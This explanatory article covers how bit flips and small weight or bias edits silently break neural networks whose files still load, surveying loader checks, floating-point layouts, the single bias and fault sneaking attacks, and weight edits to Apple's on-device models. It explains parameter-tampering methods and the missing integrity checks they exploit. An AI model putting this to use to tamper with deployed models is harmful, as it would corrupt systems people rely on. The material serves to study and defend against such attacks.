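# How small weight and bias changes break neural networks that still load and run

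## What does a program check when it loads a neural network?

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on a large set of stored numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are then saved in a file, usually called a weight file or a checkpoint. A program reads this file to run the network. An image classifier may have tens of millions of these numbers, and a large language model many billions. Most can change slightly with no visible effect, but changing one or two of the few sensitive ones can make the network mislabel nearly every picture or write nonsense, even though the file still opens and the program runs without an error.

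Corruption is any unintended or unauthorised change to the stored numbers, whether from faulty hardware, a software bug or deliberate tampering. Whether it triggers an error message depends on what the program checks when it loads the network. For common file formats, the program checks labels and sizes but hardly ever the numbers themselves.

### A classifier with fifteen parameters

An invented network that sorts fruit into apples, lemons and bananas can serve as an example small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are two measurements, redness and elongation, each between 0 and 1. The network has two layers. A layer is a group of units that all read the same inputs. Each unit multiplies every input by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, called a bias. Weights and biases are both called parameters.

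```
Hidden layer
  h1 = max(0,  2 × redness − 1 × elongation + 0)
  h2 = max(0, −1 × redness + 3 × elongation + 0.5)

Output layer
  apple  =  1.5 × h1 − 0.5 × h2 + 0.05
  lemon  =  0.5 × h1 + 1   × h2 + 0
  banana = −1   × h1 + 2   × h2 + 0.8
```

The "max(0, …)" step, known as ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. Counting the zeros, there are ten weights and five biases.

For a fruit with redness 0.8 and elongation 0.2, h1 is 1.4 and h2 is 0.3, and the three outputs are 2 for apple, 1 for lemon and 0 for banana. These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the network assigns 66.5% to apple, 24.5% to lemon and 9% to banana.

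Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also gets the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three would not change them. The difference between the highest logit and another class's logit is called the margin, which for this fruit is 1 over lemon and 2 over banana. Damage to the parameters changes the answer for a given input only if it eliminates one of those margins. A language model also ends with logits and softmax, but it has one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the probabilities are for the next token.

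### Reading the file, in three formats

Programs keep parameters in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape. The fruit classifier has four: a 2-by-2 array of hidden weights, two hidden biases, a 3-by-2 array of output weights and three output biases. A file has to record each tensor's name, shape, number type and values.

A safetensors file contains little besides tensor values and a description of them. According to *Crate safetensors*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file contains the values. At four bytes per parameter, the fruit classifier's values take up 60 bytes, and the header might list the output weights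 as 32-bit numbers, 3 by 2, from byte 36 to byte 60 of that region.

The safetensors loading routine, in *tensor.rs*, reads the header length and stops with an error if the file has fewer than eight bytes, if the declared length exceeds 100 million bytes, or if the header would run past the end of the file. It then decodes the header and goes through the tensors in order of position. Each one must begin exactly where the last one ended, and its length must equal the number of elements in its shape times the size of one element. The final tensor must end where the file ends, so a download that stopped halfway or a file with stray bytes at the end fails. If the program later looks up a tensor whose name is not in the header, it gets an error.

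This code never treats the 60 bytes as numbers. Hugging Face warns in the format notes that nobody checks the values and that a file may contain infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero). The "safe" in the name refers to protection against arbitrary code, which pickle, the older method that PyTorch uses by default, can run when someone opens a file.

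All of these tests check only the file's internal consistency, so a file for the wrong network can still pass them. A program detects the mismatch only when it tries to copy the tensors into the network it has built.

PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running networks, shows that division by loading a network in two separate calls. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a checkpoint is a ZIP archive in which one entry holds the pickled structure (names, shapes and so on) and each block of raw values has its own entry. `torch.load` reads the archive and rebuilds the named tensors, then `load_state_dict` copies them into a network that the user's code has already set up. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has by default limited what the pickled part may construct. This limit guards against malicious code but does not check the weights' values.

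Names and shapes meet the actual network in the second call. PyTorch's own tests, in *test load state dict*, expect an error if a name is missing or surplus. They also cover a relaxed setting, `strict=False`, under which the call only returns a list of the mismatches. A layer whose tensor was missing then keeps whatever values it had when the code created it, usually random ones, and the network runs. Shapes get less leeway. A user who wrote to the PyTorch forum under the heading *When load_state_dict, strict=False do not work* had a file with a classification layer for 1,000 classes and a network that expected 365, and got an error even in the relaxed setting. (That was PyTorch 1.5, an old version.)

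Each entry in a ZIP archive has a CRC32, a 32-bit checksum that will no longer match after almost any accidental change to the bytes. PyTorch writes these checksums by default, but about six years ago *Fix some bugs with zipfile serialization* turned off the comparison on reading, after trouble with PyTorch's ZIP library reporting checksum errors. The current documentation suggests that `torch.load` still ignores them, since it will open a file saved without valid checksums even though an unzip tool may fail or warn. An ordinary unzip program may therefore detect a flipped bit that PyTorch misses.

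Size checks may also depend on how the program reads the file. *PyTorch mmap weights_only security PoC*, an upload to Hugging Face, contains a malformed archive. Its uploader reports that PyTorch 2.12.1 rejects the archive when it reads the file normally but accepts it when it maps the file directly into memory. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently.

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and by ggml, its underlying library. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the layout begins with the letters GGUF, a version number and two counts. Next come metadata, including the name of the network's architecture, and then each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position. The tensor values follow after some padding. The specification describes them as "arbitrary binary data", and the layout has no checksum field. The loader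 code in *llama model loader*, a copy of a llama.cpp source file, raises an error if it cannot find a tensor by name or if a tensor's data would lie outside the file.

llama.cpp can also inspect the values, if the user asks. The developers added an option for this in llama.cpp's *add basic tensor data validation function* and left it off by default, although the companion tool for quantisation (storing parameters with fewer bits) always runs the check. The manual page distributed by Debian lists the option, `--check-tensors`, as a search for "invalid values", still off by default. How much it could find depends on which values count as invalid, and very few do.

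### Why nearly every bit pattern is a legal number

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, give the layout of FP32, the usual 32-bit floating-point format. It has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 mantissa bits that form a whole number m. Together they stand for

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

The sign bit makes the number positive or negative, the exponent bits set its order of magnitude, and the mantissa bits give its digits. The standard reserves the highest exponent value, 255, for infinity and NaN, and the lowest, 0, for zero and some extremely small numbers. So 255 out of every 256 possible bit patterns are finite numbers. Overwriting a weight with 32 random bits would therefore nearly always produce a finite number that a program can multiply by.

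FP16 uses 16 bits, five of them for the exponent with an offset of 15, and 31 of every 32 bit patterns are finite. BF16 also uses 16 bits, but it keeps FP32's eight exponent bits and has only seven for the mantissa. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and has no reserved patterns.

One bit flip (a stored 0 becoming 1, or a 1 becoming 0) can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. In FP32, the exponent field for 0.5, which is 2^−1, holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the field's top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127. In FP16, the exponent field for 0.5 holds 14, or 01110. The same flip gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768.

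INT8, by contrast, uses two's complement, the usual way of storing signed integers, in which the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

| Format | Value before | Bit flipped | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP32 | 0.5 | lowest exponent bit | 1 |
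| FP32 | 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP32 | 0.5 | last mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 |
| FP32 | 1 | top exponent bit | infinity |
| FP32 | 3 | top exponent bit | about 5.9 × 10^−39 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| INT8 | 5 | top (sign) bit | −123 |
| INT8 | 5 | lowest bit | 4 |

In an ordinary weight smaller than 1 in size, the top exponent bit is always 0. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128 in FP32 or BF16 and by 2^16, or 65,536, in FP16, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10^36 in FP32 but only about 655 in FP16. A quantised weight is a stored integer times a scale shared by a group of weights. Flips in the integer do less damage, because no single flip can move an 8-bit integer more than 128 steps. With a scale of 0.004, a flip that turns 5 into −123 moves the weight from 0.02 to −0.492. But the scale is usually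 a floating-point number, and a flip there changes every weight in the group.

If the FP32 flip hits the fruit classifier's weight of 0.5 that links h1 to lemon, the file keeps its length, header, names and shapes, so it passes every safetensors test. For the fruit described above, the lemon logit rises from 1 to about 2.4 × 10^38, which FP32 can still hold, and softmax gives lemon 100%. The same happens to any fruit whose redness is more than half its elongation, because h1 is then above zero. For all other fruit, h1 is zero, so the damaged weight has no effect and the answers don't change. Someone who tested the network only on pale, long fruit would therefore see nothing wrong.

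A search for infinities and NaN would also miss any single bit flip in a weight smaller than 1 in magnitude. In the table, it would catch the flip from 1 to infinity but not the one from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38. An infinity or a NaN requires every exponent bit to be 1, so a single flip can produce one only if exactly one exponent bit was 0 beforehand. In FP32, FP16 and BF16, no number smaller than 1 in magnitude meets that condition, so the result of the flip is always finite.

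### Four claims about a model that "loads fine"

When people say a model loads fine, they may mean that the file parses, that the model runs, that the bytes match the publisher's release, or that the model behaves as intended. They often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

A program must parse a model's file before the model can run, but a file can parse correctly and still lack most of the model. Large models are usually split into several files, called shards, with an index that records which shard holds each tensor. In *BRAINSURGERY*, Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for editing checkpoints, in part by interrupting it during a save. This left one complete shard and no index, so the remaining file was well-formed but held only part of the network.

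We learn very little about a model's output from the fact that it runs. A model is loadable if the loading program accepts it and it can produce outputs, right or wrong. Modular's *Accuracy issues*, a troubleshooting page for the company's software for running models, explains that NaN values inside a language model usually lead to gibberish or a sudden collapse in quality, with nothing in the logs to show where the problem started. Modular offers a check that halts the program at the operation responsible, but the user has to switch it on.

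The usual way to check whether two files are identical is to compare their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file's bytes. If a user's file is identical to the one the publisher released, it will parse and the model will run, provided that it did so for the publisher and the user has compatible software. The model may still behave badly, because the publisher may have released a bad file or the parameters may change in memory after the program has read an intact one. But the user can rely on tests that other people ran on the same file, at least where the software and settings match.

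A model can behave well even if its stored bytes differ from the original's. Under ggml's GGUF specification, the stored data should be close or identical to the original model's, since quantisation will alter it. Barmina and colleagues multiplied the weights of four language models by 0.5 and then by 2, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. Every tensor came back exactly in FP32, but some information was lost in FP16. Halving a floating-point number normally just lowers its exponent by one, but FP16 has a narrow exponent range, so the smallest weights start to lose digits. The resulting FP16 file differs from the original, but that alone does not mean the model is broken.

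Of the four claims, loader checks cover parsing and part of what running requires. To check the values further, a program needs something to compare them with. The verifier that Barmina and colleagues wrote for their experiments computed the expected tensors independently and compared names, shapes, number types and bytes. It caught a value that they had deliberately altered as a test. A loader that reads a file for the first time has no expected values, so it accepts 1.7 × 10^38 just as it accepts 0.5.

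### What counts as a small change

"Small" can refer to the number of parameters changed, the number of bits changed, or how far the values move. Flipping the top exponent bit of the lemon weight changes one parameter and one bit, and moves the value by 1.7 × 10^38. Editing an FP32 weight from 0.05 to 5 also changes one parameter, but it alters 20 of the 32 bits and moves the value by only 4.95. Converting a whole FP32 model to BF16 may change nearly every parameter, but it shifts each ordinary weight by at most about 0.4% of its size.

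A change to a value can be measured in absolute or relative terms. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its magnitude, which is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.002 for a weight of 0.001. The relative change is 200% in both cases.

Research on bit flips mostly measures the size of a change by the number of bits flipped. Galil and colleagues define a k-bit flip as inverting k distinct bits among those that encode a model's parameters, which doesn't measure how far any value moves. The number of flips is also a poor guide to the harm. In their experiments, two well-chosen sign flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, while as many as 100,000 sign flips at random positions caused no consistent loss in many networks. Those two flips changed few parameters and few bits, but the method that found them tends to select large weights, and flipping the sign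 of a large weight changes its value by a large amount.

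## How can a change to one output bias decide the answer?

An output bias is a number that the last layer of a network adds to one class's logit, whatever the input. Changing it shifts that logit by the same amount for every picture. A moderate increase makes the network choose the class more often than it should, and a large enough increase makes it choose the class every time. Anyone who has the undamaged network's logits for a set of pictures can calculate the damage on those pictures without running the changed network.

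### One addition, traced through softmax

For class k, the last layer computes

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the list of numbers that the previous layer produces, and w_k is the list of weights for class k. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products. The last term, b_k, is the output bias. If b_k grows by δ, the logit z_k grows by δ and no other logit changes.

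Softmax makes each class's probability proportional to e^z, where z is the class's logit, so the odds of class k against another class j are e^(z_k − z_j). Adding δ to the output bias b_k multiplies those odds by e^δ for every other class j and every input. The odds among the other classes don't change.

Suppose a classifier's logits for a picture are 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for bird, and someone adds 2 to the dog bias.

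| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability before | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Logit after | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability after | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The odds of dog against cat rise from 0.22 to 1.65, a factor of e², or about 7.4. Bird's probability stays at about a twentieth of cat's. The margin of cat over dog was 1.5, so raising dog's bias by any amount greater than 1.5 would have changed the answer to dog.

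*Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (Alam, Bag and colleagues, 2019) derives the same condition for a network with one hidden layer. Raising the bias of a losing class changes the answer only if the increase exceeds the winner's lead over that class. Lowering a bias changes the answer only if it belongs to the winning class and the decrease exceeds the winner's lead over the runner-up.

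Adding the same δ to every output bias doesn't change the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A file with 10 added to each output bias would have a different hash from the original but would give the same answers, apart from rounding.

### From one picture to a whole test set

Adding δ to the output bias of class k raises that class's score by δ on every input. The network's answer changes to k where k's score was below the highest score by less than δ, and stays the same on all other inputs.

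In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 100 pictures, of which 40 show cats, 30 show dogs and 30 show birds. On the 70 cat and dog pictures, the correct class's score exceeds the bird score by less than 1 for 7 pictures, less than 2 for 21, less than 4 for 49, less than 6 for 66 and less than 8 for all 70.

| Added to the bird bias | Answers that change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 93% |
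| 2 | 21 | 79% |
| 4 | 49 | 51% |
| 6 | 66 | 34% |
| 8 | 70 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 30% |

Accuracy stops falling at 30% because the classifier now outputs "bird" for every picture, and 30 of the 100 pictures show birds. The accuracy of any classifier that always outputs the same class equals that class's share of the test data. When classes are equally common, this matches random guessing, which gets 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000.

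Real classifiers already make some mistakes, so accuracy usually falls by less than the share of answers that change. A few of the changed answers were already wrong, and a few birds that the network had mislabeled now get the right label. A very small δ can even raise accuracy.

Lowering a bias does much less harm than raising it. If the bird bias is hugely negative, the network never answers "bird", so the only correct answers it can lose are those for the 30 bird pictures. With 1,000 equally common classes, lowering one output bias can reduce accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas raising one can reduce it to only 0.1%.

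A random bit flip in an output bias seldom raises it enough to change the answer. The apple bias in the fruit classifier is 0.05. If it is stored in FP32, flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10^37, and the network then classifies every fruit as an apple. But the next largest value that a single flip can produce is 0.8, which would change the answer only where apple's score was less than 0.75 below the highest score. In a classifier with 25 million parameters and 1,000 classes, output biases make up only one parameter in 25,000, so random faults will mostly miss them, though an attacker can target one deliberately.

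### The single bias attack

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, proposed an attack that changes a single bias. (Fault injection means disturbing hardware on purpose so that it stores or computes a wrong value.) As Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) describe it in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, the attacker picks a wrong class and raises that class's output bias so that the network chooses it. According to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), Liu and colleagues had noticed that some parameters control the outputs linearly. The output bias is the simplest example, since each unit added to it adds one unit to the logit.

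The evidence for the attack comes from simulation. Liu and colleagues mentioned physical ways to change the stored value but did not try any. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) lists the test networks as image classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

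The attack is also easy to notice. If the correct class outscores the attacker's chosen class by 3 on one picture, the attacker has to add more than 3 to the chosen class's bias to change the answer. This also changes the answer for every other picture on which the chosen class trails by less than 3. Khalid and colleagues therefore class the attack as a method for attackers who don't need to stay hidden. For those who do, Liu and colleagues proposed the gradient descent attack, which calculates how strongly each parameter affects the chosen answer and then adjusts a selection of them. Dumont and colleagues report in their review that this method changes about a thousand weights, compared with one bias in the first attack.

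Dumont and colleagues also relay the objection that Liu and colleagues tested both methods on full-precision floating-point parameters, while small devices often run networks quantised to 8 bits. In the single bias attack, the number format limits how large δ can be. An 8-bit integer can't represent a value above 127 times its scale, and if the margins are larger than that, no value that fits in the file will change the answer.

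Alam and colleagues built a network in which this seems to have happened. They trained it to perform one small step of AES, the standard method for encrypting data. The step turns each input byte into one correct output byte. The network had 8 inputs, 128 hidden units and 256 outputs, and it was right on all 256 input bytes. They converted its parameters to small integers, then tried every possible wrong value of each parameter, one at a time, on every input. Of 264,011,776 combinations, 6,978 gave a wrong answer. Output-layer weights accounted for 6,810 of these, first-layer weights for 147, hidden biases for 21 and output biases for none.

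The margin condition explains how an output bias can be harmless. Dividing the 264 million combinations by 256 inputs and about 34,000 parameters gives only about 30 wrong values per parameter, so no bias could change very much, and the margins were evidently wider than the largest possible change. Alam and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty on large parameters. In the new version the hidden biases were harmless too, and they conclude that the design prevents the single bias attack. That conclusion holds for the range of integers they tested, but if the same network stored its biases in FP32, flipping a top exponent bit could move one past any margin.

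### Why a hidden bias usually has to change more

A bias in a hidden layer affects the logits only through the weights that lead out of its unit. Raising the bias of an active unit in the last hidden layer by δ raises the unit's output by δ and moves each class's logit by δ times that class's weight for the unit. The gap between two classes' logits therefore changes by δ times the difference between their weights, as Alam and colleagues also derive. If the margin is 3 and the weights differ by 0.05, the hidden bias has to rise by more than 60 to change the answer, whereas an output bias would have to rise by only a little over 3. Dumont and colleagues similarly remark that the hidden-layer version of the single bias attack needs a "severe alteration" of the bias.

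A hidden bias usually has to change more than an output bias to change the answer, because the hidden unit's outgoing weights are usually small. The fruit classifier is an exception because its weights are large. Its second hidden unit, h2, has outgoing weights of −0.5 for apple, 1 for lemon and 2 for banana. For the fruit with logits of 2, 1 and 0, adding δ to h2's bias changes the logits to 2 − 0.5δ for apple, 1 + δ for lemon and 2δ for banana. Banana wins once δ exceeds 1, while its own output bias would have to rise by more than 2.

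Dumont and colleagues report that the hidden-layer version works only in networks that use ReLU, and *SNIFF* (2020) extends this to similar functions. ReLU has no upper limit, so raising the unit's bias can increase its output without limit. Some older networks instead use the sigmoid function, which never exceeds 1, so a sigmoid unit can add no more to a logit than the weight between them, however large its bias. ReLU's output never falls below zero, so lowering the bias can at most switch the unit off. If the unit is already off for a given input, raising its bias changes no logit until the unit switches on.

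An attacker who changes a hidden bias has fewer wrong answers to choose from. A very large increase favours the class with the largest weight from that unit, which in the fruit classifier is apple for h1 and banana for h2. No change to either hidden bias can make lemon the constant answer. A change in an earlier layer passes through several more sets of weights before it reaches the logits, so its effect is harder to calculate.

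### Shifting every answer or choosing a few

Suppose an attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake one particular person for another. If the system gave everyone the same name, its owner would notice at once. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed a more selective method in *Fault Sneaking Attack*. The attacker chooses some images and a wrong label for each, plus other images whose labels must stay correct. The method then searches for the smallest parameter change that produces all these labels, measured by either the number of parameters changed or the size of the change. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole network and can set any parameter to any value its format allows.

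One experiment compared changing weights with changing biases in a digit classifier that was 99.5% accurate. The classifier's last layer has 2,000 weights and 10 biases, and the search could change only the weights or only the biases.

| Images to misclassify | Weights changed | Success with weights | Biases changed | Success with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 458 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
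| 4 | 715 | 100% | none found | 0% |
| 8 | 1,644 | 100% | none found | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that changing biases alone can misclassify only one or two images. Taken literally this can't be right, because one large output bias misclassifies every image outside its class. Their conclusion applies when the attacker assigns different wrong labels to different images. (For a single image, one bias would in principle have been enough, although the search changed two.)

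Changing the output biases shifts the class scores by the same amounts for every image, so it can fail when an attacker wants different labels for different images. Suppose a network correctly labels one image as a cat and another as a dog, and the attacker wants to swap the two labels. Relabeling the cat image requires raising the dog bias relative to the cat bias, but relabeling the dog image requires the opposite, so no change to the biases can do both.

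Four different wrong labels can be assigned to four images in 24 ways. Ties aside, bias changes can achieve only the assignment whose four target logits have the highest total in the original network. Every assignment's total includes the same four bias shifts, so the shifts can't change which total is highest. With eight images and eight labels, only one of 40,320 assignments is possible. Even two images with different labels can conflict, so Zhao and colleagues presumably succeeded with two because the labels they chose were compatible.

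The demand for secrecy did not cause these failures, because this test protected no images and the search was free to damage all other answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the bias changes affected the rest of the test set. The margins suggest that the effect would depend on the image chosen. If the target class was losing by only 0.1 on that image, a small increase in its bias would be enough to make it win, and few other answers would change.

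A weight change can affect some images more than others because its effect depends on the input. Adding Δw to the last-layer weights of class k adds Δw · h to its logit, where h is the input to that layer and differs from image to image. Each class in the digit classifier has 200 of these weights, so the search can find changes whose effects add up on the chosen images and nearly cancel on the protected ones.

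Protecting more images greatly reduces the accuracy lost on other images. In their later experiments, Zhao and colleagues let the search change both the weights and biases of the last layer. With 16 images to misclassify and 34 to protect, accuracy on the 10,000 digits of the test set fell from 99.5% to 29.7%. With 984 protected images, it fell only to 96.9%. The accuracy of a network for CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 79.5% to 18.3% with 34 protected images and to 76.4% with 984. With only one image to misclassify and 999 to protect, the loss was 0.8 percentage points for the digit network and 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 network. When there were more than about ten images to misclassify, some of them kept their correct labels.

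For comparison, Zhao and colleagues cite best-case losses of 3.86 and 2.35 points from Liu and colleagues, also for one misclassified image. They don't say which of Liu's two attacks produced these figures, though the gradient descent attack seems more likely.

### Small weight edits in Apple's on-device models

Liu's and Zhao's groups attacked networks trained for research. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, edited two models that Apple ships inside its operating system. Both models use CoreML, Apple's framework for running models on its devices, and help decide what the system suggests to the user. The researchers changed weights, so their work doesn't test the bias arithmetic directly, but the edits had a similarly sweeping effect on the answers.

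One of the models predicts whether to group a set of events or show the most recent one. Overwriting four of its weights with extreme values changed the answer from grouping to most recent on seven of eight test inputs, each time with a reported probability of 1. The eighth input ended in an exact tie. The edit replaced 16 bytes, which is about 8% of this model's 208-byte weight file but would be a far smaller share of the many-megabyte models in the same study.

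The other model predicts whether a user will engage with a widget. Agyemang and colleagues flipped the signs of 64 bytes of weights in its final layer, and every test input changed from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged". They don't state how many inputs they tried. Reversing the signs of all the weights in a final layer turns w · h into −w · h, which would swap the two answers in a model with two classes and small biases. A large bias would produce the same answer for every input. The results don't show which effect occurred, because all the inputs were originally classified as "Not Engaged".

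Agyemang and colleagues worked on a virtual iPhone they had jailbroken, meaning they had removed Apple's restrictions on changing the system. Apple keeps these models on a sealed part of the disk, which the device verifies at startup. On a normal device, even an attacker with full administrator rights can't write there. On the jailbroken one, a single command made the sealed part writable, but a restart restored the seal and the original predictions. An attacker who also controlled the startup process might be able to make the edits permanent.

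Once the seal was no longer an obstacle, nothing stopped the edited weights from running. Agyemang and colleagues found no checksum, signature or other check of the weight bytes in the code they inspected, but there could be one elsewhere. They suggest that comparing each file's hash when the system loads it would have caught all of their edits with little overhead. They loaded the models through Apple's programming interface and saw the predictions change, but did not observe the iPhone's own services acting on a wrong prediction.

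### What takes the place of an output bias in a language model

The last layer of a language model has the same form as a classifier's, with one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Many language models, including Meta's Llama family, have no output biases, so the logit for token k is w_k · h. No single number in their files raises one token's logit by a fixed amount.

Programs that run language models often let users set a logit bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit at every step, just as changing that token's output bias would. The result differs from that in a classifier because the model produces many tokens in a row. With a large enough δ, the model repeats the same token until the program stops it. If that token is the end-of-text marker, the model instead stops immediately and returns an empty answer.

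Smaller shifts can also change the answer. Most programs pick each token at random according to the probabilities, so a token can be chosen even when its logit is well below the highest. A token with a probability of 0.1% rises to about 13% if its logit gains 5. When a program always takes the top token instead, each changed choice becomes part of the input for all later steps. If the shift has a 1% chance of changing the choice at each step, and the steps are independent, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of staying the same.

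Some models without output biases have other biases that act in much the same way. GPT-2 rescales h just before the last layer, then adds a learned bias to each number in it. Raising one of these biases by δ shifts every token's logit by δ times that token's weight for that number, on every input. This has the same effect as changing a whole set of output biases at once, in fixed proportions. Llama models rescale h without adding biases, so they have neither kind.

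Some language models also have biases in earlier layers, such as the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Later layers transform a change in one of these biases differently for each input, so the original model's margins are not enough to predict which answers will change.

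## Why do a few chosen weights break an image classifier?

A change in an early layer can make a network give the same answer for every input, even though the change's effect on the logits is hard to calculate. In the fruit classifier, flipping the sign of one weight, the 2 that links redness to the hidden unit h1, makes the network classify every fruit as a banana. After the flip, h1 is max(0, −2 × redness − 1 × elongation), which is always zero because neither measurement can be negative. The logits are then 0.05 − 0.5 × h2 for apple, h2 for lemon and 0.8 + 2 × h2 for banana. Since h2 is never negative, the banana logit is always the largest.

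A weight like this is a critical parameter, meaning that changing it, alone or with a few others, ruins the output. Large image classifiers have critical parameters too, but with 25 million numbers, there are too many combinations of flips to try them all. Researchers estimate which weights matter from their size, their position in the network and how sensitive the network's error is to them. These estimates are crude, but researchers can use them to break most standard classifiers with ten flips or fewer.

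### Estimating the damage from one flip

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. For a classifier, the loss on one picture is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The fruit classifier gave the class "apple" a probability of 66.5% for its example apple, so the loss was 0.41.

Galil and colleagues estimate how much a change to the parameters raises the average loss R by using its slope and curvature at the current values:

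ΔR ≈ g · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here θ is the list of all parameters, Δθ is the change to them, and g lists the slope of the loss for each parameter. The Hessian, H, is a table in which entry H_ii measures how sharply the loss bends as parameter i changes, and H_ij measures how parameters i and j interact.

Two simplifications make the formula usable. A trained network sits near the bottom of a valley in the loss, so the slopes are close to zero and the first term drops out. The diagonal approximation then ignores all interactions between parameters. Flipping the sign of weight θ_i changes it by −2θ_i, so what remains is

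ΔR_i ≈ ½ × (2θ_i)² × H_ii = 2θ_i² H_ii

Under the formula, if two weights have the same curvature and one is ten times larger, flipping the larger one should do 100 times the damage. If they are the same size, flipping the one with the higher curvature should do more damage.

Pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller, has long used the same reasoning. In 1989, LeCun, Denker and Solla used it in *Optimal Brain Damage* to find weights that a network could do without. Deleting a weight changes it by −θ_i, so the estimate is ½θ_i² H_ii, a quarter of that for a sign flip. An attacker flips the weights with the highest scores instead of deleting those with the lowest.

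A weight's size alone can be a poor guide to the harm from flipping its sign, because the same network can be written with different weights. Doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU unit, and halving all the weights that lead out of it, leaves every output unchanged. In the fruit classifier, the critical weight of 2 would become 4, and flipping its sign would do the same harm as before. θ² would quadruple, but the curvature would fall to a quarter, so θ²H would stay the same. Size is therefore a fair guide only among weights with similar curvature. Galil and colleagues assume that curvature is roughly similar within a layer, especially an early one.

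They also claim that choosing the largest weights maximises a "certified lower bound" on the damage. The bound holds only if the loss curves upwards by at least some positive amount in every direction. A ReLU network doesn't meet this condition, because its loss is flat in the direction of the rescaling just described. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to such networks, although choosing the largest weights may still work in practice.

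The estimate also describes the loss only near the current parameters, and flipping the sign of a large weight is a large change. When the critical weight flips from 2 to −2 for the example apple, the estimated increase in loss is about 4.5, counting both slope and curvature. The actual increase is 1.5, because h1 switches off for this fruit once the weight falls below 0.25, and lowering the weight further changes nothing. This cutoff can't be detected from the slope and curvature at 2.

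Exponent flips are much further outside the formula's range. Flipping the top exponent bit of the lemon weight of 0.5 gives an estimated loss of about 5 × 10^75, while the true loss is about 2.4 × 10^38. But an attacker only needs the formula to rank weights roughly in the right order, which it can do even when its estimates are badly wrong.

### How an error in an early layer spreads

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the brightness values underneath and adds the products. Early filters typically respond to simple features such as edges.

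The Sobel filter is a classic detector of horizontal edges:

```
 1   2   1
 0   0   0
−1  −2  −1
```

On a patch of even brightness, the top and bottom rows cancel, so the result is zero. The table shows the results for patches with brightness values of 0 and 1 after flipping the sign of the 2 in the top row, and then after also flipping the sign of the −2 in the bottom row.

| Patch | Original filter | One flip | Two flips |
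|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly bright | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Bright above dark | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark above bright | −4 | −4 | 0 |

After one flip, the filter gives the same result for a plain bright surface as for a dark-to-bright edge, and it misses bright-to-dark edges. Given a picture of a dog against a bright sky, it would signal an edge to later layers at every point of the sky. Galil and colleagues show a real example in RegNetY-400MF, an image classifier with a similar filter in its first layer. Flipping one large weight in that filter drastically changed its edge map of a Dalmatian.

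The damage covers the whole picture because the filter uses the same weights at every position. The first layer of ResNet-50 applies each filter at 12,544 positions in a standard-sized picture. A weight in the last layer is used in only one multiplication per picture and affects only one class's logit.

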